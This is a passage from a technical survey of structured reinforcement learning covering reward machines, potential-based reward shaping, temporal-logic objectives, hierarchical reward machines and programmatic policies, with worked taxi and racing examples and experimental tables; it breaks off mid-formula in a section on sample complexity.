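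*Cortex* (2026) comes closer to a policy sketch because it starts with only the ordered subtask names, and an algorithm finds where each subtask begins and ends in the recordings. The demonstrations already show the robot doing the task, whereas the agent in the crafting game had to learn how through trial and error. *PDRVLA* (2026) reused existing subtask labels where possible and had an AI model write the rest, covering about 1.88 million robot episodes. Automatic labels can be less accurate than human ones. In *Action-Sketcher*, which uses visual marks instead of names, human-made marks raised success rates by a further 7.6 percentage points, mainly because fewer of them were wrong.

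## What if the structure describes the task and not the behaviour?

Partial programs, task hierarchies and policy sketches all describe how the agent should do its task. A designer can instead describe what counts as doing the task and leave every action to the learner. This description often exists already, because someone has to program the reward function, but most learning algorithms use only the rewards it outputs. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) give the learner the function's internal structure as well. They write it as a reward machine, a finite-state machine that tracks progress on a task and determines the reward. They had introduced this idea in 2018.

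### The taxi task as a reward machine

A reward machine has a finite set of states, including a start state and usually one or more terminal states that end the task. After every action, a labelling function returns the events that just occurred, such as "the taxi picked up the passenger". These events and the current machine state determine the next machine state and the reward.

Suppose the environment state contains the taxi's square, the square where the passenger first waited, and the destination, but not whether the passenger is aboard. A machine that starts in the state Waiting can keep track of that:

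| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Pickup on the passenger's square | Aboard | −1 |
| Waiting | Any other Pickup, or any Putdown | Waiting | −10 |
| Waiting | A driving move | Waiting | −1 |
| Aboard | Putdown on the destination square | Finished | 19 |
| Aboard | Any other Putdown, or any Pickup | Aboard | −10 |
| Aboard | A driving move | Aboard | −1 |

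Putdown on the destination square earns 19 in Aboard and −10 in Waiting, although the environment state and the action are the same. The reward depends on the taxi's history, so it is not Markovian in the environment state alone. It becomes Markovian once the agent's state is the pair $(s,u)$ of environment state and machine state. If action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, then

$$u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')), \qquad r = \delta_r(u, L(s,a,s'))$$

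where $L$ is the labelling function and $\delta_u$ and $\delta_r$ are the machine's rules for its next state and the reward. Neither formula uses anything that happened before the agent reached $(s,u)$. The pairs therefore form an ordinary MDP, and any standard learning method can solve it.

Parr and Russell combined a HAM with its environment in much the same way, but a HAM limits what the agent can do. A reward machine only tracks events and doesn't rule out any policy, so the agent can still find the best policy for the task that the machine defines.

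The machine increases the taxi's table from 500 states to 800 pairs, because each of the $25 \times 4 \times 4 = 400$ environment states is paired with each of the two machine states in which the agent acts. The extra pairs arise because the environment state still includes where the passenger was waiting, even after he has got in. Any saving has to come from how the learner uses the machine.

A reward machine needs only one state to express any ordinary Markovian reward. With more states, it can express sequences, loops, conditions and tasks whose parts can be done in any order. For example, a bridge in the crafting game requires iron and wood. A policy sketch has to put one before the other, whereas a reward machine can have separate states for "iron only" and "wood only" and let the agent start with whichever is closer. A finite machine can't count without limit, so it can't express a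 reward that depends on exactly how many times the agent has visited a square.

### One step of experience for every machine state

The agent has access to the machine's rules, so after each step it can compute what would have happened in every other machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these extra experiences counterfactual, and the agent learns from them as if they were real.

Suppose the passenger is waiting at Red and wants to go to Blue. The agent drives to Blue without him and tries Putdown. All Q-values are 0, the learning rate is 0.25, and there is no discounting. The real experience is a penalty in Waiting:

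$$Q(s,\text{Waiting},\text{Putdown}) \leftarrow 0.75 \times 0 + 0.25 \times (-10 + 0) = -2.5$$

In Aboard, the same action would have earned 19 and ended the task:

$$Q(s,\text{Aboard},\text{Putdown}) \leftarrow 0.75 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 19 = 4.75$$

Plain Q-learning could make the second update only by completing a delivery by chance. Here the agent learns the value of a delivery from an illegal Putdown, before it has picked anyone up. Later trips in an empty taxi can spread this value backwards along the route.

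This works because the taxi drives the same way with or without a passenger. If the environment state had included the passenger's position, the second update would have been useless because it would have placed the passenger both at Red and in the taxi. The designer therefore gains most when only the machine records progress.

With a table of Q-values, the method converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The usual proof for Q-learning applies because every counterfactual experience follows the correct transition probabilities. The 2018 version kept a separate set of Q-values for each machine state. The two versions make identical updates in a table, but with neural networks the newer one needs only one network and is easier to implement.

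### Subtasks taken from the machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the machine to create options. Each option is trained to move the machine from one state to a particular neighbouring state, and a higher-level policy chooses among the options. For the taxi, one option would be trained to reach Aboard and another to reach Finished. While following an option, the agent earns a bonus for causing the intended transition, and the designer can add a penalty for causing a different one.

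The bonus brings back the two-exit problem. In the office example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. The option for fetching coffee learns to go to the nearest coffee machine, even if using another one would make the whole trip shorter. The higher-level policy can't correct this, because it only chooses which transition to attempt next. The hierarchical method can therefore settle on a suboptimal policy, even though the reward machine itself excludes nothing.

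### Experiments with the two methods

The main baseline was plain Q-learning, which had the same information about its machine state but did not use the machine's rules. On the office grid, with four tasks and 60 runs, the counterfactual learner quickly reached optimal performance and did much better than plain Q-learning. The hierarchical learner learned faster at first but levelled off at a slightly worse policy. The gap to plain Q-learning was larger in the crafting game, where rewards are harder to find.

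In one experiment, a simulated robot with six joints, the "half-cheetah", had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. By the end of training, the counterfactual learner averaged 9 laps and the hierarchical learner about 6. The hierarchical learner ran at full speed towards each point and overshot it, while the counterfactual learner slowed down in time to turn. The plain learner was still no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days.

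In the second task, the robot had to pass four markers and then reach a distant point, which alone earned the large reward. The hierarchical learner reached that point in under 90 steps, while the counterfactual learner was unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs. A robot that never gets near the last point would not have earned the large reward in any machine state, so imagining the other states gave the counterfactual learner little to learn from. The hierarchical learner's options helped because each marker earned a bonus, and running fast from one marker to the next was close to the best overall policy.

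The extra updates also take computing time:

| Experiment | Plain learner | Counterfactual | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting game, all tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Touching moving balls in the right order, all tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| Half-cheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

The first two rows are unfavourable partly because the agent generated experiences for every machine state of every task, not just the current one. This extra computation is worthwhile if each step happens on a real robot, but less so if the simulator is fast.

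### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer can also speed up learning by adding rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping, but these rewards can change the task by accident. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. The designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. One step forwards and one step back now earn $2 - 1 = 1$ point, so a cyclist who repeats this can eventually collect more than the goal is worth. A similar problem occurred in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

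Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over two steps, the discounted total of the added rewards is

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma\,[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] = \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_0)$$

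The potential of the middle state cancels. The same happens on a longer route, so after $T$ steps only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains. If terminal states have a potential of 0, this is $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every route that ends. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T$ shrinks to 0 and the result is the same. $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't change, so all policies gain or lose the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

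Suppose there is no discounting and the taxi's potential is 10 while the passenger is aboard and 0 otherwise. Pickup then earns $-1 + 10 = 9$ and the final Putdown earns $19 - 10 = 9$. The ten-step trip from Red to Blue in the first section still earns $-1 + 9 - 7 + 9 = 10$, but the agent receives its first positive reward on the second step instead of the tenth.

Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the MDP, any other form of added reward may make a suboptimal policy earn the most reward. Dietterich's pseudo-rewards are one of these other forms, and they can change which exit the robot learns to use.

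The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, because the remaining problem is then very easy. A designer who knew those values wouldn't need learning, but a rough estimate, such as the distance to the goal, can still help. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping produces the same updates as initializing the Q-values with the potential. A bad potential can therefore waste a lot of experience, as a bad first guess would, but it doesn't change the best policy.

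Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate potentials from the reward machine, so the designer doesn't have to guess them. They treat the machine as a small planning problem in which the agent can make any event happen immediately. Each machine state's potential is the negative of its value in this problem. In the coffee task, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 for delivery, the potential is −0.9 before the robot has coffee and −1 afterwards. Each step that leaves the machine state unchanged adds $0.9 \times (-0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09$ to the reward before the robot has coffee and $0.9 \times (-1) + 1 = 0.1$ afterwards.

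Shaping gives the robot a reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has coffee, even though breaking one fails the task. Doing nothing forever is also worth $0.09/(1-0.9) = 0.9$, so both kinds of failure are still equally bad, and delivering the coffee is still better than either. The guarantee covers the best policy, not the speed of learning. In the grid experiments, shaping helped the plain and counterfactual learners but hurt the hierarchical learner. It did not help in the continuous tasks.

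### Tasks written in temporal logic

Drawing a machine by hand gets harder as a task acquires more conditions. Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets the designer write a formula instead. Its main operators are F ("eventually"), G ("always"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). The instruction "eventually deliver, never enter the river" becomes

$$\mathbf{F}\,\text{delivered} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{river}$$

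where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". A program can translate any LTL formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads events. For this formula, three states are enough:

| Current state | Nothing relevant happens | Delivery, outside the river | Taxi enters the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | Pending | Delivered | Failed |
| Delivered | Delivered | Delivered | Failed |
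| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The taxi satisfies the formula if the automaton reaches Delivered and stays there forever. A reward machine usually has to produce a reward sooner, and the obvious choice is to end the task at the delivery with a reward of 1. This changes the instruction to "stay out of the river until you have delivered", which no longer covers the drive home. In either version, the agent only loses its reward if it enters the river, while a shield built from the same formula would block the move.

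### Why no amount of practice is enough in general

The automaton gives the agent a clear goal, which is to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. However, *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that for most formulas, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a finite amount of experience.

They consider a standard guarantee called "probably approximately correct". The designer picks a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm must then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, produce a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

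Their counterexample works like a barrier with two levers. One lever opens the road to the destination and the other tips the taxi into the river. Each pull has only a small probability $p$ of doing anything, and the agent doesn't know which lever is which. The best policy is to keep pulling the right lever, which succeeds with probability 1 however small $p$ is. But until a lever has done something, the agent can only guess, and it will be wrong half the time. To be wrong with probability at most $\delta$, it needs at least

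$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. With $\delta = 0.1$, that is 16 pulls if $p = 0.1$, 1,609 if $p = 0.001$, and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know $p$, it can never be sure that it has practised enough. In experiments with several existing algorithms, the number of samples needed rose steeply as $p$ fell.

The same difficulty affects every formula whose outcome can stay open indefinitely. A delivery may still come after any delay, and a taxi that has avoided the river for a million steps may enter it on the next. Only formulas that are always decided within a fixed number of steps avoid this difficulty, such as "deliver within 100 steps and stay out of the river during that time". With this deadline and a $p$ of one in a million, even the right lever opens the road with a probability of only about 0.0001. Choosing the wrong lever then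 barely reduces the chance of success, so the agent no longer has to tell the levers apart.

A deadline is therefore one way to get a guarantee. Yang, Littman and Carbin describe three others:

- The designer may know something about the environment. If she knows that $p$ is at least 0.01, for example, 161 pulls are enough in the lever problem when $\delta = 0.1$.
- The algorithm can report how close to optimal its policy is known to be. In the worst case, this bound is useless.
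- The designer can replace the formula with a similar goal that is easier to learn, for example by discounting.

Discounting is the usual choice with reward machines. A reward machine with $\gamma$ below 1 gives an ordinary discounted MDP over the pairs $(s,u)$, for which there are learning algorithms with finite-sample guarantees. But with discounting, the agent may prefer a different route from the one that best satisfies the formula. Suppose the taxi can take a safe road and deliver after 20 steps, or a ford that saves 15 steps but puts it in the river half the time. The safe road is better under the formula because it succeeds with probability 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 for delivery, the safe road is worth $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ and the ford is worth $0.5 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.30$, so the agent learns to take the ford. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it learns to take the safe road.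 How close to 1 the discount factor has to be depends on the transition probabilities, which the designer may not know.

### Reward machines that call other reward machines

Large tasks need large machines, and many parts of a large machine are copies of one another. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) lets one reward machine call another. In its version of the crafting game, the machine for making a book calls a machine for paper and a machine for leather, in either order, and then waits for one last event. Other machines can call the same paper machine.

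They prove that every hierarchy has an equivalent single machine, but that the single machine can be exponentially larger. The machines in a hierarchy can't call themselves, directly or through others. If the lowest machine waits for two events and each machine above it calls the one below twice, ten machines have 20 transitions in total, but the equivalent single machine has to follow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ events in a row.

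The agent treats each call as a subtask with its own policy. A HAM stays in the routine the agent chose, but here events alone determine which machine is active. If the agent sets out to make paper but finds the first ingredient for leather, the leather machine starts and the agent has to switch to it. Because the agent learns each subtask separately, the result is only recursively optimal, and this holds only approximately when neural networks estimate the values.

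Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared hand-written hierarchies with equivalent single machines on a grid of four rooms, each with a square of deadly lava. The two learned about equally fast on the simplest of three tasks, filling a bucket with milk, but the hierarchy learned faster on the two longer tasks, one of which was baking a cake. The hierarchy helped less when rewards were easy to find or when no choice of subtask could ruin the task. The counterfactual method, applied to the single machine, was slower on the long tasks because it doesn't give the agent intermediate rewards.

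### When the machine or its events are wrong

If a HAM contains a mistake, the agent does worse than it could have, and the reward shows how badly it did. A mistake in a reward machine is harder to notice because it changes the reward itself. If the designer forgets to include the river, the taxi drives through it and still receives the full reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines do not solve this problem, although they may make long tasks easier to specify.

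Even a correct machine depends on the labelling function to report events correctly. Suppose a faulty seat sensor reports a pickup when the passenger is still at the kerb. The machine moves to Aboard, the empty taxi drives to the destination, and Putdown earns 19. This error affects every reward until the episode ends, whereas an ordinary error in the reward affects one step. If the sensor gives a false alarm on 1% of steps, the chance of at least one in 50 steps is $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$. The agent may also learn to exploit the fault. If the sensor misfires mainly on bumpy squares, driving over them becomes a quicker way to earn the reward than fetching the passenger.

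The methods of Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect event detection, which they call unrealistic for many real problems. They were unsure what the machine's next state should be, even if the designer knows how often a detector fails. One option is to give the agent a probability for each machine state instead of a single state. After a pickup that may have failed, the taxi could then check the back seat before driving off. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues cite two studies from 2022 that allow for noisy labels, and *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses the case where the agent must also learn the machine.

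The original work also left open how to obtain the labelling function without writing it by hand. The 2026 work on grounding LTL instructions, described in the previous section, made progress on this, but its tests in simulated environments don't show how well the approach would cope with an unreliable sensor on a real taxi.

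## What if the learned policy must itself be a program?

In the methods described so far, the designer can read the partial program or reward machine she wrote, but she usually can't read what the agent learns, which is stored in a table of Q-values or the weights of a neural network. With a programmatic policy, the designer supplies a programming language, and perhaps a template, and the learned policy must be a program in that language.

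Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) named the approach in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted policies that people could read and software could check by formal proof. They also expected a well-chosen programming language to help the policy generalize to situations not seen in training.

### A language and a template

A policy in this language receives the history of each sensor's readings. The operator "peek" looks up one reading, such as the latest, and "fold" combines the last few, for example by adding them. Policies can also use constants, arithmetic and if-then-else.

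This language allows far too many programs to search, so the designer narrows it with a syntactic sketch, a grammar that fixes the general form of the program. (A policy sketch, by contrast, is a list of subtasks.) In the main experiment, the policy steers and accelerates a car in the racing simulator TORCS, using 29 sensors. The sketch says that the program should switch between PID controllers, a standard tool in engineering. A PID controller works from the error $e_t$, which is a target value minus the sensor's reading at time $t$:

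$$\text{action} = c_1 e_t + c_2(e_t + e_{t-1} + \dots + e_{t-4}) + c_3(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

The terms respond to the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the error. The learner has to find the constants, choose the sensors and work out when to switch controllers.

On a track called Aalborg, the learned steering program uses the car's position relative to the centre line, with a target of 0 and constants of 0.97, 0.05 and 49.98. Suppose the last five readings are 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10, so the car is drifting outwards. The action is

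$$0.97 \times (-0.10) + 0.05 \times (-0.40) + 49.98 \times (-0.01) \approx -0.62$$

which steers the car back towards the centre. If the car had stayed at 0.10 throughout, the action would be only −0.12. Anyone who reads the three constants can see that the program reacts much more strongly to drifting than to being off centre. The matching acceleration program aims for a higher engine speed when the car is almost exactly on the centre line. Together, the two programs use only two of the 29 sensors.

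### Imitating a neural network

Searching for a program by its reward alone works badly, because a small change to the text can turn a good lap into a crash. Verma and colleagues therefore train a neural network first and search for a program that imitates it:

1. The network drives a lap, and the computer records its sensor readings and actions.
2. The computer generates programs that fit the sketch and resemble the current one. It tunes their constants to match the network's recorded actions and keeps the closest match.
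3. That program drives a lap. The computer adds its sensor readings to the record, along with the actions the network would have taken there.
4. The computer repeats steps 2 and 3 until the program's reward stops improving.

Step 3 is needed because the program makes mistakes that the network doesn't. If the program steers towards a wall, the network's lap contains no example of how to recover. Without this step, the search found no program in twelve hours that could finish a race on either training track. It also failed without the sketch. Without a network to imitate, the search succeeded only on the easier track, where the program took more than two minutes per lap.

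The full method produced slower but steadier drivers than the network:

| Measure | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time, easier track | 0:54 | 1:02 |
| Lap time, Aalborg | 1:50 | 2:39 |
| Variation in steering, easier track | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Variation in steering, Aalborg | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Distance before crashing with key sensors blocked half the time, Aalborg | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| Unseen tracks completed | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

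Much of the learned program's performance comes from the designer's template. When Verma and colleagues banned if-then-else, leaving a single controller for each action, lap time rose by only 0.04 seconds on the easier track and by about six seconds on Aalborg.

### Improving the program and the network in turn

The program that best imitates a network may still drive badly. Suppose the network takes corners at high speed and stays on the track by making rapid corrections that the language can't express. A program that copies the speed without the corrections will crash. A slower program would finish, but it would imitate the network less closely.

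Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called PROPEL. It starts with a program $\pi$ and alternates between two steps. In the update step, the program stays fixed while a network $f$ learns to add small corrections that improve the result:

$$h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small constant that limits the corrections. In the projection step, the computer searches for a new program that imitates the combined policy $h$. In each round, the new program only has to be a modest improvement on one that the language can already express.

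Over $T$ rounds, the programs' average cost exceeds that of the best program in the language by an amount of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T} + \epsilon} + \beta$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the estimated direction of improvement, $\beta$ its bias, and $\epsilon$ the error in projecting back to a program. More rounds shrink only $1/T$. If $\epsilon = 0.01$, the square root is 0.14 after 100 rounds and can never fall below 0.1. The proof also assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy, so that there are no inferior local optima, and there is little reason to expect this of a car race.

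The experiments used 25 training runs per track. The table gives the median lap time and, in brackets, the share of runs that ended in a crash:

| Track | Hand-written program | Network | Program that imitates the network | PROPEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313 s (0%) | 79 s (24%) | 108 s (24%) | 94 s (4%) |
| E-Road | 323 s (0%) | 90 s (28%) | 127 s (28%) | 119 s (4%) |
| Aalborg | 244 s (0%) | 101 s (40%) | 163 s (40%) | 147 s (12%) |
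| Ruudskogen | 340 s (0%) | Crash (68%) | Crash (68%) | 125 s (16%) |
| Alpine 2 | 403 s (0%) | Crash (92%) | Crash (92%) | 257 s (16%) |

The imitating program crashed exactly as often as the network it learned from. PROPEL avoided most of these crashes, but it started with the hand-written program in the first column, which was very slow and never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL with a trained network instead, it also failed on several tracks. Some of its reliability therefore came from the hand-written program.

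### Searching for programs with loops

The racing programs have no loops, because the simulator runs them afresh at every time step. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, wanted programs that describe a whole procedure, and they wanted to find them from reward alone, without a network to imitate. They worked with Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. It can sense a marker on its own square and walls on the squares around it. A program for climbing a staircase to a marker could be:

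```
while there is no marker here:
    turn left
    move
    turn right
    move
```

The choice of language affects how well the policy performs. Decision trees, which have no loops, scored 0.02 out of 1 on the staircase task, while LEAPS scored 1. The more recent *DiPRL* (2026), whose language also lacks loops, warns that its method may settle on a readable but suboptimal program.

LEAPS turns programs into points in a continuous space. Trivedi and colleagues generated 50,000 random programs and used most of them to train two networks, one that encodes a program as a list of numbers and one that decodes the list back into a program. The training also rewards matching behaviour, so "move, move" and "repeat twice: move" should end up close together. To solve a task, LEAPS decodes random points around a centre, runs the resulting programs, moves the centre to the average of the best points,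 and repeats. It can reuse the same space for every task.

LEAPS matched or beat all the other methods on five of six Karel tasks, although it scored only 0.18 on one of them, cleaning a house. On the sixth, collecting a marker from every square, it scored 0.45 and an ordinary network scored 0.90. Trivedi and colleagues point out that their own solution to that task was longer and more complex than most of the random training programs.

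Later work tried to get past this limit. HPRL (2023) combines several programs from the learned space. *Program Machine Policy* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes such methods as limited to programs of fewer than 120 symbols and tasks of fewer than 400 steps. It instead proposes a finite-state machine in which each state, or "mode", runs a whole program. When the program ends, a transition function chooses the next mode. The programs work like options, except that the computer finds them.

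The programs need to be effective, different from one another, and useful in sequence. To encourage variety, Lin and colleagues multiply each candidate's reward by a number that depends on its greatest similarity, $c$, to the programs already chosen:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{c}}$$

This is 0.27 for a duplicate ($c=1$) and 0.5 for an unrelated program ($c=0$). A duplicate that earns 0.8 therefore scores 0.22, less than the 0.25 for an unrelated program that earns 0.5. To test compatibility, they also run each candidate in random sequences with the existing programs. They report better results than earlier methods on long tasks, and success on even longer ones without retraining. But the transition function is a neural network, so getting a readable state machine takes a further extraction step.

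### A simpler search

Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, asked whether the learned space was necessary. Their method edits the program text directly. It starts with a random program and produces 250 variants, each with one randomly chosen part deleted and regenerated according to the grammar. If a variant earns more reward, the search continues from that variant. Otherwise, it restarts with a new random program. The whole search is limited to a million program evaluations.

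This hill climbing solved all six original Karel tasks. On four harder ones, it matched or beat every search in the learned space:

| Task | LEAPS | HPRL | Improved search in the learned space | Hill climbing on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

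LEAPS aims to put programs with similar behaviour close together in its learned space, but Carvalho and colleagues found that small edits to a program's text preserve behaviour about as well, with no training. Searches in the learned space also got stuck more often. In DoorKey, the robot earns 0.5 for picking up a marker that opens a second room and another 0.5 for reaching a goal there. The learned space contained programs that scored above 0.5, but the searches didn't find them. Starting from 10,000 random programs on each task, hill climbing on text was always at least as likely to reach a good score as hill climbing in the learned space, and often much more likely.

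Both kinds of search worked with short programs. Carvalho and colleagues capped theirs at 45 symbols, so the result doesn't show that random edits would find a program several times as long. A language model can also guide the search, as in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024).

### Do programs generalise better than networks?

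Early results suggested that programs generalize better than neural networks. The 2018 racing programs finished all four unseen tracks, while the networks finished none. When Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL's programs on tracks other than the one they had trained on, most runs finished in 10 of the 20 pairings of training and test tracks, compared with 2 of 20 for networks. LEAPS programs for the staircase and maze tasks, found on grids no larger than 12×12, still scored 1 on 100×100 grids, where networks scored almost 0.

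Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) challenge the comparison in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. They believe programs have real advantages but argue that these benchmarks don't show them, because small changes let networks generalise too. Lelis is an author of both this paper and the hill-climbing one.

In the racing task, they suspected that the programs coped with sharper turns simply because they drove more slowly. They changed one number in the network's reward:

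$$\beta v\cos\theta - |v\sin\theta| - v|d|$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the centre line. When the car points straight along the track, the reward is $v(\beta - |d|)$. At $d = 0.6$, the reward is $0.4v$ with the original $\beta = 1$, so it increases with speed, but with $\beta = 0.5$ it is $-0.1v$, and the car gets a higher reward by slowing down.

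With the cautious reward, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easier training track. Ten of those 13 also finished one unseen track, and nine finished the other. Four of 15 networks learned to complete Aalborg, and all four finished both unseen tracks, with faster average laps than the 2018 programs. This shows that a network can generalise here, but not that training is dependable, since most networks never learned their own track. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that the programs would also stop generalising if the search found faster ones. They didn't test this or repeat the experiment with blocked sensors.

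For Karel, they gave a small, simple network the same few perceptions that the programs use, plus the robot's last action. The last action matters because the view can be identical whether the robot is going up or down the stairs. The table shows average scores on 100×100 grids after training on small ones:

| Task | LEAPS | Earlier network, full grid | Earlier network, same perceptions | Simple network with last action |
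|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Limiting the perceptions alone was not enough, because one of the earlier networks had the same limit and a more complex memory and still did badly. The simple network did better than LEAPS on TopOff and four corners. On the large grid, neither could handle Harvester, the task of collecting every marker.

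In a third task, driving out of a parking space, the results were mixed. Training used gaps of 12 to 13.5 units between the neighbouring cars, and the test used gaps of 11 to 12. The programs, which were small state machines, succeeded on average in 26% of training cases and 16% of test cases, while the networks succeeded in 86% and 18%. The programs' success rate fell less when the gap narrowed, and 2 of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, which no network did.

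Rajabpour and colleagues propose a better benchmark, a maze with so few walls that following one doesn't work. A language model wrote a program that uses breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that keeps a queue of squares to explore. The program solved every test maze, including those on 100×100 grids, while networks with memory scored about 0.1 even on the small grids they had trained on. The program's result comes from a single run of the program search. The program also reads the complete map of walls and the position of the goal, although the task is meant for an agent that senses only the squares around it. Rajabpour and colleagues had found the same fault, unequal inputs, in earlier comparisons.

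The case for programs is therefore narrower than it looked in 2021. A restrictive language makes the learner ignore most of its inputs and keeps it from overfitting the training track. A designer who knows which inputs matter can often get the same benefit by choosing the inputs and reward of an ordinary network. Programs should have a clearer advantage on tasks that need an algorithm with exact memory, but the sparse maze is only weak evidence of this.

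### How long can a readable program be?

*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) adopts a definition in which a policy is interpretable if a person can understand it, explain it and predict its behaviour. Researchers working on programmatic policies have mostly assumed that programs meet this standard. Verma and colleagues wrote in 2018 that experiments can't easily demonstrate interpretability. They favoured short programs instead, allowing at most five nested if-statements. When two programs had lap times within a second of each other, they preferred the one with fewer nested if-statements.

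In a small test, Trivedi and colleagues asked people with a basic understanding of programming to improve LEAPS programs for three tasks. Rewards rose by an average of 97% after three edits and 125% after five. This is good evidence that people can repair such programs, which they could hardly do by editing a network's weights. But the paper's acknowledgements mention only three participants, and the random programs that LEAPS learned from had at most 44 symbols.

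None of this work establishes how long a program can be before people lose track of it. The limits of 45 and 120 symbols reflect what the search methods could handle, not what people could read. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling jobs, caps their depth at 4 because large programs are hard to understand, even though deeper ones can perform better. Size can grow quickly with depth. A full decision tree with four levels of yes-or-no tests has 15 tests, and one with ten levels has 1,023. *DiPRL* leaves checking whether its programs improve interpretability to future work.

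The effect of even a very short program can be hard to predict. The steering program for Aalborg is one line long, and a reader can work out which way it will turn the wheel for any set of sensor readings. But to know whether the car will get round the next corner, she also needs to know how the car handles and what the track looks like, and the program contains neither.

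## How much experience does structure save, and what does a wrong constraint cost?

MAXQ roughly halved the experience needed for the taxi task, and Parr and Russell's HAM cut the experience needed for their maze by a factor of 33. Neither figure shows where the saving came from. Structure can leave fewer values to learn, put fewer decisions between the start and the reward, make an early success more likely, or let the agent reuse what it learned elsewhere. The source matters because some of the savings depend on ruling actions out, which is also what makes a wrong constraint harmful.

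### Fewer values to learn

Suppose an MDP has $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, and the learner can try any action in any state as often as it likes. By a standard result for discounted MDPs, the number of samples it needs to find a policy whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the best is of order

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2}$$

if we leave out logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples. The formula describes the hardest MDPs of a given size, so many problems need fewer.

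With a partial program, the number of choices summed over all choice points replaces $SA$. If every choice lasts one step, the rest of the formula stays the same, and the experience needed falls in proportion to the size of the table. The taxi program then needs about a third less experience, and Deliver–Patrol needs one nineteenth as much.

The same calculation explains only a small part of the speedup in the maze, where the HAM shrank the table by a factor of just over three but sped up learning by a factor of 33. A worst-case formula can't predict the speed of a particular learner, but a gap this large suggests that most of the gain came from something other than the size of the table.

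### Fewer decisions before the reward

One candidate is the number of decisions. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, study its effect on regret, which is the reward that the best policy would have collected minus the reward that the learner did collect. They start from UCRL, an algorithm that acts as if the environment were the most favourable one consistent with its data. Its regret after $T$ steps is at most of order

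$$D\,S\sqrt{A\,T}$$

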